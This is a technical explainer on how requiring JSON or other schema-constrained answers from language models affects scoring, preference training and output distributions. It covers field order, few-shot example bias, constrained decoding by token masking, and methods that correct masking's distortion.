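# Free-form and schema-constrained answers from language models: effects on scoring and on alignment training

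## Free-form and schema-constrained answers

A language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing the text piece by piece. A free-form answer is in ordinary language with no required structure, like the answers people read in a chat window. A schema-constrained answer has to fit a structure, or schema, that the developer prescribes. One example is an object in JSON, a text notation that stores data as named fields with values. Software often needs schema-constrained answers because a program can read a value from a named field without interpreting prose. Researchers want them for the same reason when they have thousands of answers to score.

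The choice of answer format matters for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers and users intend. Much of the evidence in that field consists of scored answers, and developers train models on some of those answers. If a required format changes the answers or the scores, it can also change the evidence and the training.

### One question in two formats

Suppose a user asks: "Should I tell my friend her business plan is weak?" A model answering in prose might write:

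> Yes, but I'd first ask her what kind of feedback she wants. If she is about to sign a lease, I'd tell her this week and start with the one problem that could make the plan fail. If she is only considering the idea, it can wait.

Under a schema with one field and two permitted values, the same model returns `{"answer": "yes"}` or `{"answer": "no"}`.

The prose keeps the conditions (the lease, the kind of feedback she wants) and the advice on how to go about it. It also matches what users see. But measuring how often a model recommends candour across a thousand such questions requires a human reader or a second language model, and two readers may disagree about whether "it can wait" counts as a yes.

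The JSON answers are easy to count, but a model that would advise tact and one that would advise bluntness both return "yes", so the results don't show how their advice differs. A model whose prose mostly amounts to "it depends" must still pick one of two words, so the results can show a firm opinion that its prose would not contain. Allowing "depends" as a third value would fix part of this. So would adding a text field for the reason, but the scorer would then have to read prose again.

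### Tokens and the output distribution

Models write in tokens, which are short strings, often whole words but sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken at the step when it was picked. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all its possible answers to a prompt.

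For the business-plan question, that distribution covers an enormous number of wordings. Suppose answers in favour of telling the friend have 60% of the probability, answers against have 10%, and answers that amount to "it depends" have the other 30%. Under a yes-or-no schema, that 30% must be divided between yes and no, and the split may not match the six-to-one ratio of the other answers.

A format requirement can change a model's output distribution in two ways. A format instruction in the prompt can affect the probability of every token. Constrained decoding, applied during generation, blocks tokens that would break the required structure. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately in open-weight models and traced most of the accuracy lost to format requirements to the prompt.

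Some evaluations read the model's token probabilities directly instead of having it write an answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), for example, introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the benchmark's free-form mode, the model writes a response and one or more judge models (language models that score another model's answers) grade it against a rubric. In its A/B mode, the model sees an aligned and a misaligned reply as lettered options, and the benchmark compares the probabilities of the two letter tokens, so it needs no judge. For the friend's plan, option A might be an honest warning and option B false praise. The comparison shows which ready-made reply the model favours, but not whether it would write either one.

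### The range of constraint

There are several options between open prose and a fully fixed answer. Some are set in the prompt and others through the API, the interface a developer's software uses to send requests to a model.

| Level | What the developer does | What can come back about the business plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | Sends only the question | The paragraph of advice above |
| Prose with a marked final answer | Asks for a closing line in a fixed form | The advice, then "Answer: yes" |
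| Format instruction | Describes the JSON object in the prompt | Usually the object, sometimes with commentary around it or a different field name |
| Few-shot format examples | Adds sample questions with correctly structured answers | Usually the object, in the pattern of the samples |
| JSON mode | Switches on an API setting for valid JSON | Any valid JSON, including `{"advice": "it depends"}` |
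| Schema-enforced output | Gives the API a schema to enforce | "yes" or "no" in the "answer" field, barring a refusal or a cut-off reply |
| Forced tool call | Makes the model call a named function | A function call with the verdict as its input and no text before it |

Marked prose is close enough to plain prose that studies sometimes use it as their unconstrained baseline. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared natural language with JSON, but its example of a natural-language prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by "The final answer is". The reported gap is therefore between JSON and prose with some structure.

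A model can fail to follow format instructions and few-shot format examples. Anthropic's documentation page *Structured outputs* lists invalid JSON, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the errors developers may meet even with careful prompting. Many researchers combine instructions and examples. For example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*, described every field to the model, showed an empty template, and then gave worked examples before the actual problem.

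OpenAI's API has two features for structured answers. JSON mode came first, and schema enforcement followed in the next calendar year, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. JSON mode guarantees output that parses, except in some edge cases, and leaves the choice of fields to the model. The model also still needs an instruction to produce JSON. Without one, it may produce whitespace until it reaches its length limit, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*.

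Schema enforcement also determines which fields the output contains, though a valid object can still hold a wrong value. Anthropic uses constrained decoding and adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) that explains the expected format. When a researcher sends only a question and a schema, the model therefore also receives a format instruction, perhaps without the researcher noticing. Neither company forces refusals to fit the schema. OpenAI reports them in a separate field, while at Anthropic the refusal message takes precedence over the schema and may not match it.

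A tool is a function that the developer describes to the model by name, purpose and inputs, such as one that looks up the weather. A developer can get a structured answer by inventing a tool, such as `record_verdict`, and forcing the model to call it. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the API then writes the opening of the model's reply, so neither an explanation nor hidden reasoning can precede the call. Anthropic says its testing suggests no loss of performance, but gives no figures. Several of its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls with an error, while others, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, accept them. Forcing the call does not ensure that its inputs fit the schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a separate strict setting that does.

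The order of the table is approximate. A developer can vary the schema in the prompt, the examples and the enforcement independently, as Lee and colleagues did. An enforced schema with a long free-text field may allow a model a freer answer than an instruction to reply in one word.

### Three effects of format

Format can change the content of a model's answer, whether the scorer interprets that answer correctly, and what a model learns from training on it. Any of these effects can shift a reported score, and they call for different remedies.

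In Lee and colleagues' tests, all six open-weight models lost accuracy on average when they had to answer in a structured format, while three of the four closed models, the newer ones, showed little or no loss from the format request alone. The order of fields can cause such a loss. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, so it gave its answer before doing any visible reasoning. That model is long out of date, but the example shows the problem with this order: a model that writes "yes" first can only justify it afterwards. In the same study, however, JSON mode raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on a medical classification task.

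The scorer can go wrong even when the answers are identical. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. On one multiple-choice question about running speed, both models answered correctly, but the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put the letter B inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command. An extractor is the program that finds the final answer in a model's text, and one that searched only in the box gave credit only to the trained model. Over 500 questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 percentage points with that extractor and 9.8 with one that also accepted answers in the text, even though both scored the same outputs. The same error can happen with the business-plan question, where a program that searches for the word "yes" will miss "Tell her,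 but kindly", which also recommends telling her.

There is less evidence on training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took training sets known to induce misalignment, including bad medical advice and insecure code, and rewrote the prompts in other formats without changing the content. It then measured how often the trained models gave misaligned but coherent answers, and concluded that format alone can greatly affect how well such training works. The experiment changed the format of the prompts, not the answers, so it supports a general suspicion that format affects training more than it supports a specific suspicion about JSON.

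These effects also take different amounts of work to check. Re-scoring stored outputs with a second extractor takes little work. Checking whether the model would have answered differently in another format requires generating new answers in that format, and checking what the model learned from training requires training at least two models.

### How preference training uses answers

Much alignment training relies on comparisons, because it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

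A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, the better one usually called "chosen" and the other "rejected". A person, a judge model or a scoring program can decide which is better. For the business-plan question, the chosen answer might be the paragraph quoted earlier and the rejected one a cheerful "Don't spoil her excitement!" Prose answers like these differ in many respects at once, including length and tone, and the model can learn any of these differences in training. Answers in the yes-or-no schema differ in a single word, which makes the comparison cleaner but provides no information about tact.

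Developers train a reward model on many preference pairs until it scores the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones. It can then score new answers that nobody has compared. A judge model typically uses a written rubric in its prompt, but a reward model learns to score only from its training pairs, so its scores are most trustworthy for answers that resemble those in the pairs. If it was trained only on JSON objects, its scores for paragraphs may be unreliable.

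Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that uses the reward model to train a language model. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. PPO limits the size of each adjustment (hence "proximal") because a large shift towards answers the reward model scores highly can ruin the language model's other abilities. The language model writes new answers in every round, so their format depends on the prompts used in this phase, which need not match the format of the original pairs.

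Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of answers, without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without generating new answers. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The format of the pairs directly affects the result because training changes the probabilities of the tokens in those stored answers, including braces and field names.

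Li and colleagues had to choose a format for such pairs when they built training data for logical deduction. "Natural" responses, which the model gives when shown the problem alone, are in their view closer to ordinary language and to what the model produces for users, but are hard to score. "Formatted" responses, in JSON, are easy to score, but differ so much from natural language that the difference "may impact the learning process during model alignment". They tested this by training on both kinds, and the natural responses gave better results on most of their measures.

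## Writing the format instruction and its examples

Li and colleagues used a long prompt to get JSON answers, but a format instruction can be much shorter. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of structured-output software, uses an instruction of a few sentences for school mathematics problems. It tells the model to reason before answering, shows a JSON object with a "reasoning" field followed by an "answer" field, and explains what belongs in each. Worked examples in the same format follow the instruction.

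For the business-plan question, a light instruction might read:

```
Answer the question. Respond in this JSON format:
{"reason": "your reasoning", "answer": "yes, no, depends or decline"}
Use "depends" if the advice turns on a fact you don't have.
Use "decline" if you would not give advice on this.
```

A heavy instruction gets the same verdict and asks for a good deal more on the way:

```
Answer the question. You must respond with one valid JSON object and
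no text outside it. Fill in every field.
{
  "situation": {
    "restatement": "the question in your own words",
    "people_affected": ["each person and what is at stake for them"],
    "missing_facts": ["each fact that could change the advice"]
  },
  "considerations": [
    {"point": "one consideration", "favours": "yes or no",
     "weight": "low, medium or high"}
  ],
  "reason": "how the considerations lead to the answer",
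  "answer": "yes, no, depends or decline",
  "confidence": "a number from 0 to 1"
}
Use "depends" if the advice turns on a fact you don't have.
Use "decline" if you would not give advice on this.
```

The heavy version looks more careful, and a researcher might expect better answers from it. Most of the evidence favours the light one.

### The format and the field names

JSON is the usual choice of format, but it is not always the best. *Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) compared it with XML, which puts each value between named tags, and with plain key-value pairs. The tasks were slot filling (picking details such as a date out of a user's request) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). Across 13 open-weight models and seven benchmarks, changing the format changed scores by 2 to 46 F1 points, depending on the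 model and the dataset. F1 falls when a model misses items or reports wrong ones. *Lost in Formatting* (2026), which draws on more than 280 experiments in information extraction, also found that no format was always best.

A researcher therefore can't safely copy the format from someone else's study. Lepagnol and colleagues suggest choosing it separately for each model and dataset, using a small development sample. How much scores differ between formats probably depends on the task as well. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that on hard mathematics problems GPT-4o-mini lost 28 percentage points under a long JSON schema and the same amount under its XML equivalent.

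Better prompts and extra training can reduce the differences in performance between answer formats. *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2025) reports that such methods cut the variance in ChatGPT's performance across ways of marking off an answer from 235.33 to 0.71 squared percentage points, which is a drop in standard deviation from about 15 percentage points to less than one.

A field's name can also work as an instruction, because it is already part of the text the model is continuing when it starts to write the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, renamed a single field from "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps" and changed nothing else in the schema. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81.27% to 89.08%, while Llama-3.2-3B's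 fell from 60.50% to 48.45%.

In those runs, Le changed the field's name only in the schema that the decoder enforced, and the prompt still called it "steps". When the long name appeared in both places, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.46%, and six of the seven models scored higher than they had with the neutral name. The mismatch between prompt and schema may explain part of Llama's loss. A developer who renames a field in the schema should also rename it in the prompt.

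The same mechanism could bias answers to a question of advice. A field called "risks", unlike the neutral "reason", could lead a model to list what is wrong with the friend's plan, and perhaps to recommend telling her.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose by answering before reasoning when they review hardware designs. Each model had to judge whether the code was correct and explain why, and the default schema put the verdict first. Moving the reason ahead of the verdict, with no other change, raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant for all three models.

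Another version kept the verdict first and told the model to trace the design's signals step by step. The answers became three times as long, and accuracy fell by a point on average. In 15 responses under the default schema, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) also found that a conclusion-first format undid the benefit of a reasoning prompt, but it studied only one puzzle.

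Putting the answer before the reasoning clearly helped in at least one case. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, picks among several statements. Putting the answer first lowered the task's score (lower is better) from 0.092 to 0.050 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 0.142 to 0.082 for one with 3 billion. The paper's explanation is that reasoning about a wrong option can lead the model to choose it.

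Reasoning first also had a practical drawback there. In a version built on another model, 16 of 500 reason-first outputs ended before the model gave an answer, while none of the answer-first outputs did. Excluding those outputs barely changed the comparison, so they don't explain the effect of order.

Putting the reason before the answer is the better default when the model has to work something out, provided the length limit leaves room for the answer. Advice about a friend's business plan resembles neither checking a circuit nor matching a statement to a picture, so it is worth trying both orders on a sample of such questions before choosing one. The order probably matters less for models that reason in a hidden trace before they write the object.

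### Answers outside the list

A model sometimes breaks the format when it would choose none of the permitted answers. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that Qwen-VL, when it had to give its rationale first, produced JSON wrapped in code markers and abstentions such as "None of the options provided". Simple extractors could not parse either. Outright abstentions were rarer when the answer came first, so the number of abstentions in an evaluation can depend on field order as well as on the questions.

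The instructions above therefore include "depends" and "decline". A single value called "other" would merge two different replies. A model answers "depends" when its advice about the friend's plan depends on a missing fact, and "decline" when it gives no advice. Each value needs a short definition in the prompt, or the model may use "depends" for any question on which people disagree.

Adding values such as "depends" and "decline" to the schema can change which answer a model gives. A model that would say "yes, but gently" in prose might choose "depends" because the schema offers it. One way to check is to collect prose answers to a sample of the questions, have a person sort them into the same four categories, and compare each category's share with its share of the schema answers. The "decline" count also won't include refusals that don't follow the schema.

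### How much of the schema to show

Lee and colleagues tested whether a fuller prompt reduces the accuracy models lose when they answer in a required format. They kept the task description the same and added the schema, two worked examples, or both. The table averages the JSON results in their appendix across six open-weight models run without constrained decoding. Each figure is the change from free-form accuracy, in percentage points.

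| Added to the task description | Graduate science | Competition mathematics | Logic puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | −5.2 | −6.8 | −2.1 | −4.7 |
| Two examples | −8.0 | −4.8 | −1.7 | −4.9 |
| Schema and two examples | −7.6 | −8.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |

The fullest prompt did worst on average, but the averages differ by only about a point and the order varies by model. Qwen3-32B lost about twice as much with the examples as with the schema, while SmolLM3-3B showed the reverse. Lee and colleagues conclude that neither schema descriptions nor examples remove most of the loss. They did not test a prompt that merely names JSON, so their results don't show whether that would cause a smaller loss.

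Fan varied the schema by giving models 100 competition mathematics problems, from the hardest level of a standard set, under four instructions of increasing complexity. The shortest required only an answer. The light one added a field for reasoning, the medium one added a list of steps, and the heavy one used a nested object in which the model also had to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list pitfalls and describe an alternative method. The table shows the length of each instruction in characters and the accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

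| Model | Free-form | Answer only (73) | Light (117) | Medium (177) | Heavy (1,774) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The light schema barely reduced these models' accuracy, but accuracy fell at each step after that for all three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above 90% at every level in the original batch, but scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the heavy-schema condition. He attributes the drop to changes in the API service, but Sonnet's original score is weak evidence that the heavy schema doesn't affect strong models.

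A long instruction lowers accuracy somewhat even without JSON. Fan wrote a 1,280-character prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the heavy schema. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 88.7% with a one-line request to think step by step, 80.7% with the long prose prompt and 52.5% with the heavy JSON schema. Much of the drop with JSON came from the output limit. Haiku hit the 2,048-token limit in 49% of its JSON answers, and its accuracy recovered to 84.0% when the limit was 8,192. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it didn't improve accuracy. The gradient also changed prompt length, number of fields and nesting depth together, so their effects can't be separated.

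GPT-4o's 17% under the shortest instruction has a different cause, since that schema has no field for working through the problem. A model can still write its working before the object, because a prompt can't prevent this, which may be why Haiku and GPT-4o-mini lost little under the same instruction.

Forcing a function call does remove that space. In another batch on the same problems, Fan found that GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free form, 51% in the API's JSON mode, 34% with the heavy schema in the prompt and 10% when it had to call a function. The 9-point gap between free form and JSON mode was not statistically significant.

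When forced to call the function, the model wrote a median of 328 tokens, all in the function's inputs, compared with 752 in its free-form answers. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini used the function in 8 of 100 answers and scored 57%, close to its free-form result. So the 10% mostly reflects a lack of room to work through a multi-step problem. It is weak evidence of how JSON syntax affects accuracy, and it comes from a small, older model without hidden reasoning.

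The light instruction is the practical choice for the friend's business plan. An extra field is worth adding only if someone will use what the model writes in it, so the heavy version's "confidence" field is worth having only if the researcher plans to analyse it.

### Choosing the examples

Few-shot examples show a model the required format more concretely than a description does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises giving every example the same structure, because the model imitates the pattern. It says about four to eight examples are useful, with little improvement beyond that. This is general prompting advice, not a test of format instructions. Still, Lee and colleagues used only two examples, and more might have worked better.

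The answers in the examples also influence the model's own answers. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a judge model that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. They kept those answers fixed and varied the balance of "Yes" and "No" verdicts in the judge's four examples. With three "Yes" verdicts and one "No", the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers on one dataset, where human annotators accepted 56.5%. On a second dataset it accepted 83.0%, against 63.5% for the annotators. With three "No" verdicts and one "Yes", the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the annotators' rate on both datasets.

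Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so the "Yes" examples strengthened that tendency while the "No" examples had to counteract it first. They tested each skewed balance with only one set of examples, and the "Yes"-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. A separate test with a single example showed an effect in the same direction, which the mix of types could not explain.

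Accuracy also depended on which examples were chosen. With one example in the prompt, measured accuracy on the first dataset ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws of that example. The best draw scored 16 points higher than using no example, but the average gain over all five was about 6 points and not statistically significant.

Labelled examples can also strengthen a bias a model already has. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o inferred students' learning styles from their conversations with an AI tutor. With examples in the prompt, it recognised 112 of 114 students of the more common type and none of the 39 of the opposite type. Without examples, it also favoured the common type, but less strongly.

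On multiple-choice questions, the position of the right answer can become a hint. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) made the same letter correct in all five examples of a test prompt, which changed performance markedly in smaller models and somewhat in larger ones. A model's reasoning doesn't always show that it is relying on such patterns. According to *ABCD* (2026), GPT-OSS used them openly in its reasoning, Qwen3-8B relied on them implicitly, and Gemma-3-27B barely used them.

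For the business-plan question, four examples could cover the four permitted answers once each, in an order that changes from one prompt to the next. They should be about subjects unrelated to the question, such as whether to repaint a kitchen before selling a flat. An example about giving a colleague honest feedback would also reveal the researcher's view of candour. The reasons in the examples should be of similar length, so that "yes" doesn't always come with a longer reason than "no".

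For a schema as small as the light one, the simplest option may be to use no examples and let the template show the structure. If the model needs examples to produce valid JSON, the researcher can run the evaluation with several balanced sets of examples and report the average and spread of the results.

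## Enforcing a schema during generation

Instructions and examples make valid JSON likely, and constrained decoding makes it almost certain. But constrained decoding can also change how often the model gives each permitted answer.

### Blocking tokens one step at a time

The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid answer. A parser, which is a program that checks text against a grammar, follows the answer as the model writes it. Each new token then takes four steps:

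1. The parser works out where the partial answer stands in the grammar.
2. The software lists the admissible tokens, meaning those that could still lead to a valid answer.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks the next token from them.

This procedure is called masking. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the mask as a list with a one for each allowed token in the vocabulary and a zero for every other token.

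Suppose a model is answering the business-plan question under the yes-or-no schema. After `{"answer": "`, it assigns 40% to "yes", 10% to "no", 35% to "it" (the start of "it depends") and 15% to everything else. Only "yes" and "no" can lead to a valid object, so the software blocks the rest and rescales these two to 80% and 20%. If the software picks "yes", only the closing quotation mark can come next, so it forces that mark even if the model gave most of the probability to a comma and the words "but gently".

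### Tokens and grammar symbols

The symbols of a JSON grammar, such as a brace, a colon or a permitted value, have different boundaries from a model's tokens. One token might contain both a closing quotation mark and a closing brace, and another might contain only the first two letters of "yes". This problem is known as token misalignment, and *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* describes it as the main source of complexity in software that enforces a grammar.

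*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a formula language with operators called `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. After the tokens "b" and "v", the parser has not advanced, because it does so only when an operator is complete. A second component, the lexer, tracks the characters of the unfinished operator and has narrowed the options to those three. The software needs both components to determine which tokens to allow next.

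*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that misalignment between tokens and grammar symbols can also significantly lower accuracy. If the software admits only tokens that match one grammar symbol exactly, it blocks the token that combines a quotation mark and a brace and makes the model write them separately. The paper's method, DOMINO, interferes as little as possible with the model's usual tokens. It does much of the matching in advance, so it adds little or no delay.

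Even when the text is fully determined, the model may be able to spell it with different tokens. *Grammar-as-a-Drafter* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would normally merge the last space of an indent with the quotation mark after it. The most probable token the mask allowed was a single space. The model then wrote the indent one space at a time and the word "house" in three pieces, using about 40% more tokens. Both spellings give the same valid text, but the model conditions its later output on the tokens, and the usual spelling matches how the tokenizer encodes training text.

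Permitted values can have the same problem. According to *Lost in Space* (2025), Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "culture" with and without a leading space, which look identical to a human reader. A researcher who writes a grammar by hand should check where the model would normally put spaces, since a grammar that forbids them may push the model towards a token it rarely uses there.

### Masking and true conditioning

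Masking would change a model's output distribution even if tokens and symbols matched perfectly. In the formula below, *p* stands for the model's own probabilities, *x<sub>i</sub>* for the next token, *x<sub><i</sub>* for everything before it, and *V* for the set of admissible tokens at that point. Masking picks an admissible token with probability

$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in V} p(t \mid x_{<i})}$$

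and never picks any other. The alternative is to start from the model's probabilities for complete answers, remove the invalid answers, and rescale the rest once. If *L* is the set of valid answers, each valid answer *x* then has probability

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in L} p(x')}$$

This is true conditioning, which preserves the ratios between the probabilities of valid answers. If one valid answer was three times as probable as another, it remains so. Masking rescales the remaining token probabilities at every step by an amount that depends on how much probability it has just removed, so the ratios between complete answers can change.

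Özgü and colleagues show the difference with strings of five binary digits. A valid string either starts with 1 or consists of five zeros, so 16 of the 17 valid strings start with 1. If the model picks every digit at random, each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. Under true conditioning, each valid string then has probability 1/17.

Under masking, both first digits are allowed, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros, so the model has to write 00000. That string therefore gets probability 1/2, while each of the other 16 gets 1/32. The mask checks only whether a valid string can still follow the first 0, regardless of how unlikely the model was to write one.

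The same thing can happen with the friend's business plan. Suppose the model gives one of four short answers, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 |
| "Yes, but first ask what feedback she wants" | 0.20 |
| "No" | 0.10 |
| "No, unless she is about to sign a lease" | 0.40 |

The grammar permits only a bare "Yes" or "No". Under masking, the first word is equally likely to be "Yes" or "No", and the mask then blocks any qualification, so the final answers are also split 50/50. True conditioning keeps only the two bare answers and rescales their probabilities, from 30% to 75% for "Yes" and from 10% to 25% for "No".

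True conditioning isn't necessarily a better measurement than masking. If qualified answers are counted by whether they begin with "Yes" or "No", the unrestricted answers split 50/50, and masking happens to reproduce that split. True conditioning gives the split among only the unqualified answers. A researcher who wants to know which way the model leans might prefer the 50/50 result. Neither result shows that 60% of the unrestricted answers had a qualification, and no change to the decoder can recover that information unless the schema has a field for it.

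The distortion is easier to criticize when the model is forced to give an answer it almost never gives. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix. The model assigned a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which no longer exists in the library version in use, and 19.21% to its valid replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It assigned 0.20% to the forced answer, `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else.

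Masking raised `matrix_power` to 57.70%. The mask allowed the token "matrix" because some valid function names begin with it, and the model picked it 60.46% of the time. An underscore came next, and then the mask blocked "rank", which had 99.59% of the probability at that point. Most of the remaining probability went to "power". The replacement function stayed at about 20% because it starts with a different token.

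### Grammars that reject good answers

A grammar can also reject valid answers. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested six models on programming tasks with a checker that rejected some correct programs. For example, it did not allow forward references, where code refers to something it defines later. When a model started to write one, the checker blocked it and the model continued with less likely text, sometimes until it reached the time or length limit.

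On one benchmark, at the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B passed all the tests in 82.3% of attempts without the checker and 72.3% with it. It ran out of time or tokens in 3.5% of the constrained attempts and almost never in the unconstrained ones, so those failures explain only part of the ten-point gap. In a separate experiment with a grammar that accepted every valid program, constrained decoding outperformed unconstrained decoding by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

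A yes-or-no schema that leaves out "it depends" has the same defect, but its failures are harder to notice than a program timing out.

### Corrections and their costs

To turn masking into true conditioning, the software needs one more quantity at each step. Call it *h*: the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would end with a valid answer. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule:

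$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{valid}) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot \frac{h(x_{\le i})}{h(x_{<i})}$$

In the four-answer example, *h* is 0.4 at the start, because 40% of the answers are bare. It is 0.6 after "Yes" (0.30 out of 0.50) and 0.2 after "No" (0.10 out of 0.50). The corrected probability of "Yes" is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 75%.

For real answers, computing *h* means adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that the exact calculation is #P-hard even when the only requirement is that the answer ends at a fixed length. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle, and no efficient general method is known for solving them. Practical methods therefore estimate *h* or avoid computing it.

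The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without a mask and the researcher discards any answer that doesn't fit the schema. The remaining answers follow the model's own distribution, conditional on fitting the schema. In the business-plan example, this takes an average of 2.5 attempts per valid answer. Rejection sampling becomes impractical when valid answers are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B wrote 500 test files for a database program, and only 2 fitted the grammar.

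*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) named the problem of sampling from the true conditional distribution "grammar-aligned decoding". Its algorithm, ASAp, initially treats every admissible beginning as certain to lead to a valid answer, as masking does. Each sample reveals some continuations that break the grammar. ASAp subtracts their probability from its estimate of *h*, so later samples avoid beginnings that rarely lead to a valid answer. With enough samples, it converges to the correct distribution.

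ASAp can need thousands of samples to get close to the target distribution, according to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues. On their database task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from that distribution than samples from plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp amounts to sampling without replacement, because it removes each invalid answer after finding it. When there are very many invalid answers, this takes about as much computation as rejection sampling.

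**Backtracking.** AdapTrack goes back and changes earlier tokens. In the matrix example, once "rank" is found to be blocked, it recalculates the probability of "matrix", which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9%, the ratio of those two figures, and otherwise returns to the start and picks a different token. *AdapTrack* reports improvements over masking of up to 38.93% on function calls taken from real code and up to 7.84% on a general programming benchmark. Going back requires generating extra text, and the method's theoretical guarantee accounts only for the dead ends found so far.

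Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues revise a valid answer using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes repeated random changes to a sample. Their software generates an answer with masking, cuts it off at a random point and writes a new ending, also with masking. It always accepts the new version if the model's own probabilities favour it enough, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time.

In the simplest variant, every revision starts the answer from scratch. In the business-plan example, this variant always accepts a change from "No" to "Yes", but accepts a change from "Yes" to "No" only one time in three, because the bare "No" is a third as probable as "Yes". The share of "Yes" rises from 50% to 67% after one round and 72% after two, and approaches 75% with further rounds. Every intermediate answer is valid, so a researcher can stop at any time, but each round requires more generation.

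Sequential Monte Carlo develops several partial answers in parallel and copies the more promising ones. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) adds a simpler statistical model that predicts likely valid endings, which lets the method work with far fewer parallel answers.

**Training a small correction.** Özgü and colleagues estimate *h* in advance with a system called SHIM. It collects 1,000 unconstrained answers for a grammar and records the parser and lexer state at every token and whether the finished answer was valid. A small model learns to predict validity from those states and the next token. During generation, SHIM uses these predictions to reweight the tokens that the mask allows. In the business-plan example, the small model would learn that about 60% of answers that begin with "Yes" are valid, compared with 20% of those that begin with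 "No".

They tested it with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas. The table averages their results. KL divergence measures how far a method's distribution is from the true conditional distribution, and is zero when the two are identical.

| Method | Average KL divergence | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
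| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

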